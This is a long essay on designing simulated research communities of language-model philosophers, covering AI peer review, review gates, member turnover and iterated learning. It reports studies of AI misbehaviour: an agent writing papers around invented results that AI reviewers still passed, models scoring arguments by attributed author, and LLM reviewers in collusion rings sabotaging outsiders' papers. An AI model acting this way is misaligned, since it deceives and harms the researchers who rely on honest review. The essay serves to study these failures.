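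Authors can exploit an AI reviewer that gives high scores too easily. *BadScientist* (2025) describes an agent that wrote machine learning papers around invented results. AI reviewers often raised concerns about the integrity of these papers but still scored them high enough for acceptance. A designer could address this with a rule that no paper passes, whatever its score, until every serious concern is answered.

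Philosophers rarely report data, but a simulated one might still cite a paper that doesn't exist, attribute to Parfit a convenient view he never held, or claim without evidence that "most people" share an intuition. A program with access to a library can check the first two and could at least require evidence for the third. But checking sources won't reveal a missing premise in a polished argument. The paper on average utilitarianism contains no invented facts, and a reviewer has to think about its argument to notice what is missing.

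### The name above the argument

A reviewer may also judge an argument by who supposedly made it. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, began with 26 exploratory conversations in which an AI auditor showed Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o a political argument, first without a name and then under several names. In one conversation, Sonnet 4 rated the strength of an unattributed argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing at 0.65. The score fell to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, co-chair of the centre-left SPD, and the response included a comment that the position did not fit her party. In another conversation, the score for an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. The model's reasoning was that if even Lindner favoured reform, the economic pressure must be severe.

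An unexpected name could lower a score or raise it. The model also gave conflicting accounts of good practice. It ended one conversation by writing that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, and another by writing that it is important to consider the source.

Earlier ratings in these conversations may have influenced later ones. Loi therefore preregistered a larger study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, in which each rating came from a separate request. It collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialized evaluator. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two opposing arguments about American AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, and the College Republicans.

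| Argument | Rating under CODEPINK | Rating under College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The study measures the bias by subtracting one gap from the other:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301.

A general preference for one organization would change both gaps by the same amount, and a better text would raise both ratings in its row, so both effects cancel out. The remaining difference depends on the combination of name and content. Here the model rated the national security argument much lower when it carried an antiwar group's name. The study had no anonymous condition, so it can't show whether the model penalized CODEPINK or rewarded the College Republicans.

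GPT-4o and the specialized evaluator stayed below 0.05 in every comparison, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each exceeded it on at least one German and one Swiss topic.

In a simulated community, the names would be those of philosophical schools. If a simulated Kantian wrote a paper conceding a point to the consequentialists, a reviewer might lower its score because a Kantian would not say that. Longino's condition of uptake requires members to change their minds in response to criticism, and this kind of scoring would discourage them from doing so.

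Anonymous review removes the label that identifies the author. A program can do this perfectly, whereas human referees may have heard the author give the paper as a talk. Clues in the text remain, such as a fondness for quoting Kant, and so do the reviewer's own leanings. A model that has learned to favour a conclusion can still overrate a weak argument for it, whoever the author is.

Loi argues that when readers cannot check a claim themselves, it matters who is making it and what that person stands to lose by saying so. Loi accepts ignoring the source when readers can inspect the claim directly, and most of a philosophical argument can be inspected directly. But some parts are closer to testimony, such as an author's report that a case seems wrong or that a long search turned up no counterexamples. If a committed utilitarian admits that pushing the man off the footbridge seems wrong, the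 admission carries more weight than it would from a Kantian, because it is awkward for the utilitarian's theory.

A simulated utilitarian has no career or reputation to lose by admitting this, unless the community's rules give it one. A slightly different prompt might also have made it say the opposite. Its identity is therefore weaker evidence than a human author's, and hiding it loses less information. The designer could have reviewers score the argument anonymously, then reveal the author's school and ask separately whether it makes any of the author's reports more believable. The designer could check whether the reviewers are biased by repeating Loi's test with a Kantian paper and a utilitarian paper, submitting each under both labels.

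## What a review gate does to a simulated literature

A biased or careless reviewer does more damage when there is a review gate, because reviewers then decide what later members can read. If reviewers keep making the same mistake, it can affect everything those members think about.

### One paper's route

Suppose nearly every member of a community defines knowledge as justified true belief, and one member writes a three-page paper about Smith and the ten coins. A program removes the author's name and sends the paper to two reviewers. One finds the case too contrived to matter. The other objects that Smith was never justified, because nobody can be justified in believing something false. The author replies that, on this view, someone misled by a perfect forgery would have had no justification for trusting it. An editor, usually another member, reads all this and decides. If the editor accepts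 the paper, members searching for work on knowledge in the next round can find it. If not, the author can revise, resubmit or drop it, and hardly anyone else learns of the case.

Some systems also put a gate on the criticism. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), reviewing agents write comments alone and then judge one another's. The system discards any comment that at least three of the other five reviewers oppose. This should remove many weak complaints, but if a paper defended the usual definition, it could also remove the ten-coins objection before the paper's author saw it.

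### What the filter lets through

Suppose that 20 of 100 submitted papers are sound, and that a reviewer passes 80 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones. The reviewer passes 16 sound papers and 24 unsound ones, so 40 percent of accepted papers are sound. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy must also approve each paper, and the two make mistakes independently, about 13 sound papers and 7 unsound ones are accepted, and the sound share rises to 64 percent. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the share stays at 40 percent.

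| Arrangement | Papers accepted | Share of them sound | Sound papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 40 | 40% | 4 |
| Two reviewers who always agree | 40 | 40% | 4 |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating the first's verdict half the time | 30 | 48% | 6 |
| Two independent reviewers | 20 | 64% | 7 |
| One reviewer, with up to three attempts, each before a new independent reviewer | 72 | 27% | Almost none |

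Two copies of one model probably belong near the middle of the table. *ScholarPeer* (2026) measured how much reviews of the same paper differed. Human committees scored 0.43, the most varied automated system scored 0.31, and models fine-tuned to write reviews scored between 0.01 and 0.02. Nearly identical reports can hardly come from independent judgments, though reviewers who word their reports differently can still make the same mistake.

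The last row shows that resubmission weakens a gate, since an unsound paper has a 66 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Human authors can take advantage of this because their reviewers are inconsistent. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which a second committee changed 23 percent of decisions and about half of the list of accepted papers. Inconsistency also gives a sound but unpopular paper another chance. In a community of copies, the same reviewers may reject that paper for the same reason every time.

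### How dissent disappears

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which sound papers the reviewers reject. Suppose that 2 of the 20 sound papers challenge an assumption that nearly everyone shares. Reviewers could pass the other 18 papers 88 percent of the time and these two only 10 percent of the time, and still pass about 80 percent of sound papers overall.

Even a much milder bias can matter if it acts for many rounds. Suppose reviewers pass 40 percent of the papers that accept the usual definition of knowledge and 30 percent of those that reject it. Suppose also that members write their next papers in the same proportions as the ones they have just read. Each round then multiplies the odds that a paper dissents by 0.3/0.4, so after t rounds

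odds after t rounds = starting odds × 0.75^t.

If 20 percent of papers dissent at the start, 1.4 percent do after ten rounds. This decline is diversity collapse, because arguments against the dissenters played no part in it.

The result depends on authors adapting their work to the literature. If a fixed fifth of the members submit dissenting papers whatever they read, the dissenters' share of accepted papers will stay at about 16 percent under the same reviewers. This is a good reason to give members lasting commitments. But authors whose training or instructions reward acceptance will learn what reviewers like, and they may then become reviewers themselves. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) includes this loop in a model of science. In the model, acceptance reinforces an author's line of research, and the author's taste as a reviewer then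 moves towards the work they now produce.

The archive can also feed past decisions back into review. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) describes a community in which a panel reviews each paper without knowing who wrote it. Another agent then reads a random sample from the archive to calibrate its decisions and runs a tournament among related papers. The sample should keep standards steady, but it also means that new papers are judged against those already accepted.

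Reviewers who score papers one at a time will not notice the narrowing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow a handful of templates. The designer therefore has to measure the variety of the whole set, for example by its entropy. Comparing the variety of submissions with that of accepted papers would help show whether the reviewers or the authors are causing the narrowing.

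Philosophy may have gone through something similar. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, examined the contents and changing editors of *The Philosophical Review*. They suggest that analytic philosophy emerged in America among a variety of approaches and came to dominate at least partly because journals promoted it effectively. Many analytic philosophers would say that good arguments persuaded the editors, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

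### What simulated research communities have shown

The first simulations with language models covered small parts of this process. *AgentReview* (2024) gave models the roles of reviewers and decision makers. *CABAL* (2026) observes that such systems mostly start after somebody has decided who reviews what. *ResearchTown* (2024) represented a research community as a network and simulated reading, writing and reviewing within it. *AgentRxiv* (2025) gave separate groups of agents a shared archive where they could upload papers and search one another's by similarity.

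More recent simulations follow a literature for years of simulated time. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 worlds with more than 40,000 simulated researchers in total. Each researcher picked real computer science papers to submit as its own. Three reviewers read each paper's title, abstract and topics. Accepted papers became available for others to cite. Researchers who ran out of funding left.

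Papers close to their author's recent work had a 48.0 percent chance of acceptance, compared with 21.8 percent for those furthest from it. Yet the accepted papers in the second group averaged 1.98 citations, against 0.95 in the first. Reviewers didn't know who the authors were, so they can't have held papers to a higher standard because an author had changed direction. Perhaps authors chose less suitable papers when they moved into areas they knew less well. The researchers who moved furthest had fewer acceptances and less funding, and only 41 percent of them were still active after ten years, compared with about 53 percent of the others.

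In the three largest worlds, all 53 research directions still had active researchers after ten years, although about half of the researchers had left. This is only mildly reassuring for philosophy, because the list of directions was fixed, and human authors outside the simulation wrote the papers and kept supplying variety. A community can also divide its attention evenly among knowledge, free will and ethics while holding a single view on each.

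Jin and colleagues also found that resubmission raised the yearly load per active reviewer from 2.25 reviews to 6.64, even without any growth in the number of researchers.

Li and colleagues studied reviewers who compete with the authors they review. In 90 simulated conferences, language models could give an honest score, lower a rival's score or, in some conferences, raise an ally's. Some belonged to rings of five whose members wanted one another's papers accepted. Under one set of rules, ring members running on a DeepSeek model marked down outsiders' papers in 75 percent of the cases where they could, compared with 12 percent for other reviewers. When told to count only their own acceptances, ring members still did so in 39 percent of cases. A Qwen model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The prompts offered sabotage as an option and stated its payoffs, so these rates may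 overstate what reviewers would do unprompted. Still, a school of philosophy also has a name and a shared interest, so a designer should check whether its members mark down outsiders.

A rule that only published authors may review can make this worse. In simulations with simpler, rule-following agents, established researchers' papers had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers' when everyone reviewed honestly. With sabotage and collusion, the gap was 2.7 points.

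Assigning reviewers at random helps against rings. In a pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got only 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through collusion when assignment was random, but 71 percent when each ally's request to review a paper had a 30 percent chance of success. The protection comes from the ring being a tiny part of the pool. If a paper has R reviewers, and its author has m allies in a pool of A people, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

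Rm / (A − 1).

A school that makes up a fifth of the community keeps nearly the same influence however large the community becomes. Random assignment of reviewers also disadvantages minority schools. In a community of 100 with four reviewers per paper, an author from a school of five has an 85 percent chance of having no reviewer from their own school.

The closest system to the community in this section's first example is Station, a research environment that Du and Chung used for machine learning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). Six agents at a time choose their own projects. A reviewer agent decides which papers enter an archive that later agents read, but anyone can post unreviewed ideas in a permanent public forum. Given the research questions from three published papers but not their results, the agents rediscovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average,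 while the other systems tested averaged about 21 percent or less. Du and Chung did not test Station without the gate, so we don't know whether it helped. The forum is a sensible precaution because an agent whose paper fails review can still post its counterexample there.

### Should review come before publication?

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021) argue that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would post papers in a public archive when they thought them ready, and journals would later collect the best ones. Heesen and Bright judge both systems by how efficiently they produce knowledge.

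Heesen and Bright argue that peer review before publication delays papers, takes up researchers' time and gives a few editors too much power, and that there is little evidence that it does its job. Reviewers often agree with each other barely more than chance would predict, and papers in prestigious journals don't appear to be methodologically better than others. Almost any paper can get published somewhere, so publication alone is weak evidence of quality. Reviewers also rarely catch fraud. Heesen and Bright don't promise that dropping review before publication would end intellectual fashions, because authors would still want their peers' approval. They also concede that famous authors might attract an even larger share of attention, though nobody knows whether this would happen.

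Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* adds that science is a "strong-link problem": progress depends on the quality of the best work, not the amount of bad work. Losing Gettier's paper, for example, would have harmed philosophy far more than publishing a hundred dull defences of the definition it refuted.

Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, go further and argue that open review would also be better at identifying good papers. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each reviewer is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of reviewers grows. When reviewers are right 51 percent of the time, a majority of 100 is wrong about 38 percent of the time, while a majority of 100,000 is almost never wrong. Arvan, Bright and Heesen prove similar results for numerical scores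 and for reviewers who value different features of a paper. Open review need not take more work, because public reviews accumulate, whereas a journal usually ignores reviews a paper received elsewhere.

The theorem assumes that reviewers are independent, which copies of one model are not. It also assumes that they are better than chance, which they may not be on an unpopular paper. Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, models established researchers as favouring work that agrees with their own. In this model, the chance of publishing a revolutionary idea approaches zero as the jury grows. For example, if each reviewer independently has a 30 percent chance of approving such a paper, a majority of three approves it 22 percent of the time and a majority of eleven only 8 percent. Arvan and colleagues expect reviewers' biases to cancel out in a large and varied crowd. That is more plausible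 for the whole academic profession than for a thousand copies of one model.

The best defence of review is that people can't read everything. An article in Times Higher Education warns that an unfiltered archive would be a "discoverability nightmare", and says any replacement would need a way to assess papers and tell readers the result. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* replies that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of changing systems and some ways review before publication helps to avoid bias. Heesen and Bright do take seriously review's value as a guarantee for outsiders, such as journalists, who can't judge the work themselves.

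### When members can read everything

Some of these considerations do not apply in a simulated community. A new community has no old system to replace. A program can hide authors' names without refusing any papers. Reviewers can help authors improve their work without deciding whether others may read it. The people who use the results may want a guarantee, but a final review can provide one without restricting what members read before then.

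Scarce attention is a smaller problem for members that read quickly, but it remains. If 100 members each write an 8,000-word paper, one round produces 800,000 words. Station's agents had to summarize their work once their context reached about 300,000 tokens. A member could read the papers in batches and keep notes, but it would then remember only what it had noted. If it used a search program instead, the program's ranking would largely determine which papers it read, much as a review gate would. A search by similarity might also keep returning papers that sound like the member's own.

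Another reason for review is that bad arguments can persuade language models, as Hao and colleagues found. For such readers, philosophy isn't purely a strong-link problem, because a bad paper can do harm as well as waste time. A gate protects them only if its reviewers are harder to fool than they are. If both are copies of one model, an argument that would mislead the reader will probably mislead the reviewer too.

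### Ways to keep rejected dissent alive

The simplest remedy is to publish everything and attach the reviews. Later members can see both the ten-coins case and the complaint that it is contrived. They should read the paper before the reviews, since other members' verdicts influence models even when no reasons are given. Arvan and colleagues suggest showing experts' average score separately from everyone's, because a large difference may reveal either an organized campaign or groupthink among the experts. A philosophical community could similarly report each school's scores separately. Publishing everything would also preserve failed attempts. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) found that records of such attempts sped up later agents' research but could also keep a capable agent from trying something different.

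Reserved places act directly on selection. If the editor accepts the best 40 percent of each school's papers, no school's share of published papers falls in a round merely because reviewers from other schools dislike its premises. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, propose related reforms for human journals, including more varied editorial boards. According to Daily Nous, they expect most resistance from philosophers who think the mainstream analytic method is superior. If those philosophers are right, reserved places direct attention to worse work, but a designer who already knew which method was best would need the community less. A more practical weakness is that reserved places protect schools, not individuals. A member of the majority who discovers the ten-coins case would still have to get past the majority's reviewers.

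Rival journals would give that member somewhere else to submit the paper. If two journals each have a 10 percent chance of accepting it and a third, run by critics of the usual definition, has a 60 percent chance, at least one will accept it 68 percent of the time. As with resubmission, more unsound papers will also be published, so readers need to know which journal accepted a paper and which rejected it. The journals also need reviewers that really differ, preferably because they run on different models, and members have to read the other schools' journals. Otherwise each school will publish its own mistakes and never hear the objections to them.

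Finally, the designer can audit a random sample of rejections, which takes much less work than reviewing everything again, but the auditor has to be more accurate than the original reviewers. In the example with one reviewer, 60 papers are rejected and only 4 of them are sound. An independent auditor with the same accuracy would recommend accepting 20 of the 60, of which about 3 would be sound. An auditor who passed 95 percent of sound papers and 5 percent of unsound ones would recommend about 7, of which nearly 4 would be sound. Because dissenting papers may be rare, the sample should include extra papers that reviewers rejected for an unfamiliar premise.

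The designer can also test the gate with a paper whose value is already known. Arvan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them. The journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws". For a community whose models were trained only on texts written before 1914, the obvious test is to submit Gettier's three-page paper and see whether the gate accepts it.

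## Replacing members with fresh reasoners

Even if a review gate accepts Gettier's paper, the members who read it may have spent many rounds defending the definition it refutes. Replacing some of them might help. An author who has written ten papers defending justified true belief has a reason to keep believing in it regardless of its merits, because giving it up means admitting that the papers were wrong. A newcomer can read the same papers and adopt their good arguments without sharing the author's commitment to the definition. Qian's experiment suggests that seeing their own earlier answers makes simulated philosophers much less likely to change their minds, even though they have no careers to protect.

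### One funeral at a time

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with ..." not because it convinces them. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time."

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) notes that direct tests have given little support to the idea, implied by Planck's view, that older scientists are slower to accept new theories. Age was only a minor factor in who accepted evolution in the years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones did.

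Azoulay and colleagues tested whether a field changes after a leading figure dies. They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase was concentrated in influential work. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number of their least cited papers did not increase.

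Most of this growth came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield while the star was alive. They weren't the star's old rivals, and they weren't necessarily young. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the star's papers. The stars do not seem to have kept these outsiders out deliberately, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the main funding panels and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a prominent person. They also warn against applying the results to fields that are organized differently, as philosophy is, with its small teams and cheap research.

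The evidence that age itself matters is more disputed. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, describes a study of 12.5 million scientists. As the scientists aged, their papers became less "disruptive" but more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways. The study counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older research in its field. With each year of age, scientists cited papers that were about a month older on average.

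In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object that the index measures citing habits. If two later papers cite an article but not its sources, and a third cites both, the article scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, with only three citations. Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive countries in science by this measure. The study also linked the end of mandatory retirement in the United States to the citing of older work, but they point out that the effect was statistically clear in only two years and amounted to about 0.3 years.

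Scientists may also be able to stay innovative by changing fields. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers who kept moving into new fields with those who stayed in a few. Late in their careers, the ones who moved were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers as specialists were at the start of theirs. This finding relies on the same disputed index, and people who change fields may differ in other ways. Still, a designer could easily try this in a simulated community by moving a member from the theory of knowledge to ethics instead of replacing it.

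Between the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020, acceptance of a priori knowledge rose in philosophy departments because of turnover in their membership, while the philosophers who answered both surveys moved slightly away from it.

Azoulay and colleagues' results are the most useful for designing a simulated community, and they support bringing in outsiders rather than beginners. The researchers also found some evidence that fewer outsiders entered a subfield when the star's close collaborators controlled access to funding or publication. Replacing a leading Kantian might therefore achieve little if its allies still reviewed every paper on Kant.

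### Three ways to start again

A designer can replace a simulated philosopher in at least three ways, which differ in how much of the old member survives.

| Kind of turnover | What the newcomer lacks | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a member's memory | Its past papers, replies and private notes | The same weights, and usually the same persona prompt |
| Training a new model on the community's literature | Any record of having written the papers, and whatever the community never wrote down | The original model's leanings, plus the literature's assumptions |
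| Recruiting a differently trained model | The community's shared prior and its unwritten background knowledge | The leanings its own training gave it, and whatever it reads on arrival |

Clearing a member's memory takes almost no effort. The program restarts the member with an empty context window and a reading list, which also ends any drift built up over a long conversation. The new member cannot recall having defended justified true belief, so its old answers no longer constrain it. With the same weights, however, it will probably find the same arguments convincing. If it is still prompted to defend the definition, it will do so again. Models also tend to prefer text written by the same model, so the new member may favor its predecessor's papers.

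Training a new model is a more thorough change, but it can make the literature's mistakes harder to find. A member that reads an argument in its context window can reread a premise and check whether it is true. A model trained on a thousand papers that all assume the premise is more likely to assume it too, and there may be no passage for it to re-examine. The new member may then pick up the literature's commitments but lose some of the arguments, which is the opposite of what turnover was supposed to achieve.

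Outside recruits most closely resemble the people who entered star scientists' subfields after the stars died. A model trained on different texts might question a premise that every copy of the original model accepts. It may also misunderstand the community's technical terms or raise objections that members have already answered. An ordinary model from another company would be less of an outsider than one trained on different texts.

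### The pull of the shared prior

The main difficulty with turnover comes from a mathematical result about language. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied what happens when people learn a language from others who learned it the same way. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about the language that produced it, and produces data for the next learner. In a community of philosophers, the hypothesis would be a philosophical view and the data what its holder writes.

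Suppose there are two views, A and B, and every newcomer starts with a probability of 0.7 for A. Each newcomer reads one paper by a member of the previous generation. Nine times out of ten the paper supports its author's view, and otherwise it is misleading and supports the other one. By Bayes's rule, a newcomer who reads a paper supporting B gives A a probability of

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

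A newcomer who reads a paper supporting A gives A a probability of about 0.95. Each newcomer then picks a view at random, weighted by the probabilities they give the views. Statisticians call this sampling from the posterior.

If the whole community starts at B, the chance that a newcomer in the next generation adopts A is 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.28. In the following two generations it is about 0.45 and 0.55. If the community starts wholly at A, the figures fall instead, to 0.88, 0.81 and 0.76. Both sequences approach 0.7. In general, if b is the chance that a newcomer adopts A after reading a believer in B, and a is the chance of the reverse, then

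long-run probability of A = b / (a + b).

Here that is 0.281/(0.281 + 0.120), or 0.70, and each generation closes about 40 percent of the remaining gap.

The process settles at the prior because, once 70 percent of authors hold A, the newcomers' assumptions about who writes what are correct, so 70 percent of them adopt A after reading and updating. Whether A is true does not affect the calculation. Even if the founders had excellent reasons for B, a newcomer has a 65 percent chance of holding A after five generations. Griffiths and Kalish proved that learners who sample in this way end up at their shared prior however much data each one receives.

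The result assumes that all learners have the same prior and the same rules for learning and for producing data. Copies of one model with cleared memories meet this condition almost perfectly, while humans meet it only roughly. The result also requires that each learner sees only what the previous generation produced, and that it is possible to leave any view.

### What breaks the result

Longer reading lists slow the drift without changing where it ends. If each newcomer reads five papers by one author instead of one, only about 2 percent adopt A in the first generation, and the community takes about 20 generations to get halfway to the prior. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that if the lessons get slightly longer each generation, the original teaching can survive indefinitely. A growing archive might have this effect until it no longer fits in a member's context window.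 However, longer lessons preserve whatever the founders taught, including their mistakes.

The result changes in a different way if newcomers always adopt the more probable view, roughly as a model does at temperature 0. In the example, they would follow the paper they had read, and the long-run probability of A would be 0.5. But if papers were misleading 35 percent of the time, no single paper could outweigh the prior's slight leaning toward A, and every newcomer would adopt A at once.

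Reading several authors can also exaggerate the prior. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) extended the question from single chains to whole populations. If each newcomer reads one paper by each of three authors but treats the papers as three pieces of evidence from a single source, the share of a large community holding A rises to about 93 percent, even if everybody starts at B. Newcomers make this mistake whenever they count three papers as independent support for a view, forgetting that the authors learned it from the same people.

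Mixing the newcomers' priors changes where the community ends up. If half the newcomers start with a probability of 0.7 for A and half with 0.3, the community settles at 0.5. This has some value because it preserves both views, but the community still forgets the founders' reasons and comes no closer to the truth.

Fresh evidence does bring the long-run probability closer to the truth. Suppose that B is true and that each newcomer also makes one observation, which is misleading 10 percent of the time. The long-run probability of A then falls from 0.70 to about 0.32. If A is true, it rises to about 0.91. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) simulates chains of this kind, in which learners sample the truth themselves but can pass on only a limited amount of information. Learning was faster when each learner took two samples instead of one. In one version, chains beat lone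 learners even when they could pass on very little, because losing information pushed estimates towards the middle of the range, which happened to be near the truth. A shared prior can also help if it happens to be near the truth.

In philosophy, the closest equivalent to a fresh observation is an argument that a newcomer checks for itself. If the newcomers are copies, their checks are not independent, because each generation may approve the same invalid step. But some arguments need only one good check. If everyone who reads the ten-coins case permanently gives up the old definition, the chain has entered a state it never leaves, which Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. Their result that the chain converges to the prior then no longer holds. The danger of drifting back to the prior is therefore greatest for trade-offs between principles and intuitions, where no argument permanently persuades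 everyone.

The ten-coins case also has to reach each new reader. If members read the founders' original papers as well as those of their immediate predecessors, its transmission does not depend on a long series of retellings. Human philosophers still read Plato for much the same reason, although a review gate or search program may determine whether a simulated newcomer ever sees the founders' papers.

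### Chains of language models

Experimenters have used this drift to measure a language model's prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), copies of a model learn from one another's answers through their prompts, and the researchers run the chain long enough to draw out that prior. They caution that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Even so, a designer could run such a chain on a philosophical question before starting the community. If the community later arrived at the same answer after many replacements, its papers might have had little influence on that answer.

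A chain can also strengthen a bias. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of ten simple neural networks learned words for quantities. Words like "at least three", which stays true as you add more objects, were easier to learn than words like "an even number of", which keeps switching between true and false. The first generation started with random meanings, and over the generations the words became more like "at least three". The networks copied one another imperfectly, and their errors tended to favor meanings that were easier to learn. Philosophers might similarly favor tidy principles, which are easier to learn than a list of exceptions.

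When members train on the community's literature, they also risk model collapse, the deterioration of models that learn from model-written text. Rare material tends to disappear first, which in a philosophical literature would include minority views and unusual objections. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed this process for ten generations with two models of about seven billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so damage could pass between generations only through the text.

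One of their measures was how closely similarities in sentence structure matched similarities in meaning. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the starting text was artificially regular, the score similarly rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. A designer who inspected such a community after three generations might conclude that retraining had improved it.

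Guo and colleagues also tried discarding 30 percent of the passages before each round of training. Discarding the worst ones prevented the eventual decline, but discarding random ones did not. A larger model identified the worst passages by testing whether a reader could answer questions from each passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary kept its meaning. This result is encouraging for a community with reviewers, although a clear and consistent defence of justified true belief would pass all three tests.

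### Sixteen models instead of one

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West asked whether a group of different models would deteriorate more slowly than a single one. They use "knowledge collapse" to mean a decline towards a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. They divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its own share. In each of ten rounds, every model wrote new text, and Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the results and trained each model on an equal share. They then measured how well the models predicted unseen Wikipedia text.

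A single model was best only for the first few rounds, then its predictions rapidly got worse. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had seen little text, but it improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best. With a larger model, groups of sixteen did best. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real Wikipedia text helped mainly the single model and hardly changed the best group size.

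An ecosystem of different models slowed the collapse, at least with models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. The reasons are less clear. Hodel and West suggest that text that is stale for the model that wrote it can still be informative for another. But the total amount of text was fixed, so each model in a larger group also trained on less of the damaged text per round, and they think this accounts for part of the benefit.

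The scoring is also a poor fit for philosophy. Hodel and West treated Wikipedia as the truth, so any move away from it counted as a loss, whereas a community of philosophers is supposed to move away from its starting point when it finds a mistake. Their result supports retraining several models on different parts of the literature instead of one model on all of it, mainly to avoid losing ideas, but it doesn't show that the group would choose well among the ideas it kept.

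### Forgetting what an objection was for

Newcomers can also lose something their predecessors had good reason to keep. For example, the footnote about whole lives in the paper on average utilitarianism was meant to block the objection about killing people. Suppose the members who remember this objection leave, and their successors read a survey article that mentions the footnote but not the reason for it. One of them, who likes simple theories, proposes that the average should cover only people alive at the time. Nobody objects, and the community adopts a worse theory that looks like a simplification.

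The literature may even make this more likely, because authors rarely repeat an objection that everyone considers settled. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, collaborators' output fell after a star's death, which shows that turnover has drawbacks as well as benefits. Lingfei Wu, a senior author of the study of 12.5 million scientists, told Pittwire that he now recommends twenty-year-old papers to his students. This habit helps a field maintain its institutional memory, but his team treats it as a reason fields are slow to change.

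A designer could attach to each qualification in a theory the objection that made it necessary. Before removing a qualification, a newcomer would have to state the objection in its strongest form and explain why it no longer applies. To test whether the community still understands its own theories, the designer could give a newcomer a paper with a qualification removed and see whether it notices the resulting problem. This test works better with an objection that the community discovered itself, because a model may recognize other objections from its training.

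The community could also replace its members gradually. If a randomly chosen tenth of them leave in each round, about 35 percent of the founders remain after ten rounds and can explain the footnote to anyone who asks. But their presence may discourage newcomers from challenging them, as the stars seem to have discouraged outsiders. As a compromise, the founders could answer newcomers' questions but not review their papers.

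## Testing reasoners on questions with known answers

A community may replace its members and reviewers many times and still have only its own opinions to judge its conclusions by. Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for adding an outside standard. Carl Shulman would test rival ways of reasoning on questions whose answers people can establish by proof, by experiment or by waiting for events, and then trust the reasoners that did best on those questions to do philosophy. The other plan is the ladder of graders, which starts with human philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and considers Shulman's plan arguably the most promising.

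### A science of rules

Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts about advanced AI, explained the idea in an 80,000 Hours interview. It builds on constitutional AI, a method in which developers write rules in plain language and a model judges which of two responses follows them better. Shulman proposes writing rules for good reasoning and developing "a science of which kind of epistemic rules are effective". His rules include asking whether you would judge the evidence the same way if it favoured the other side, and stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. Some journals already enforce the second rule by accepting studies before the results are known. Shulman says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, while studies accepted in advance replicate about as well as they should.

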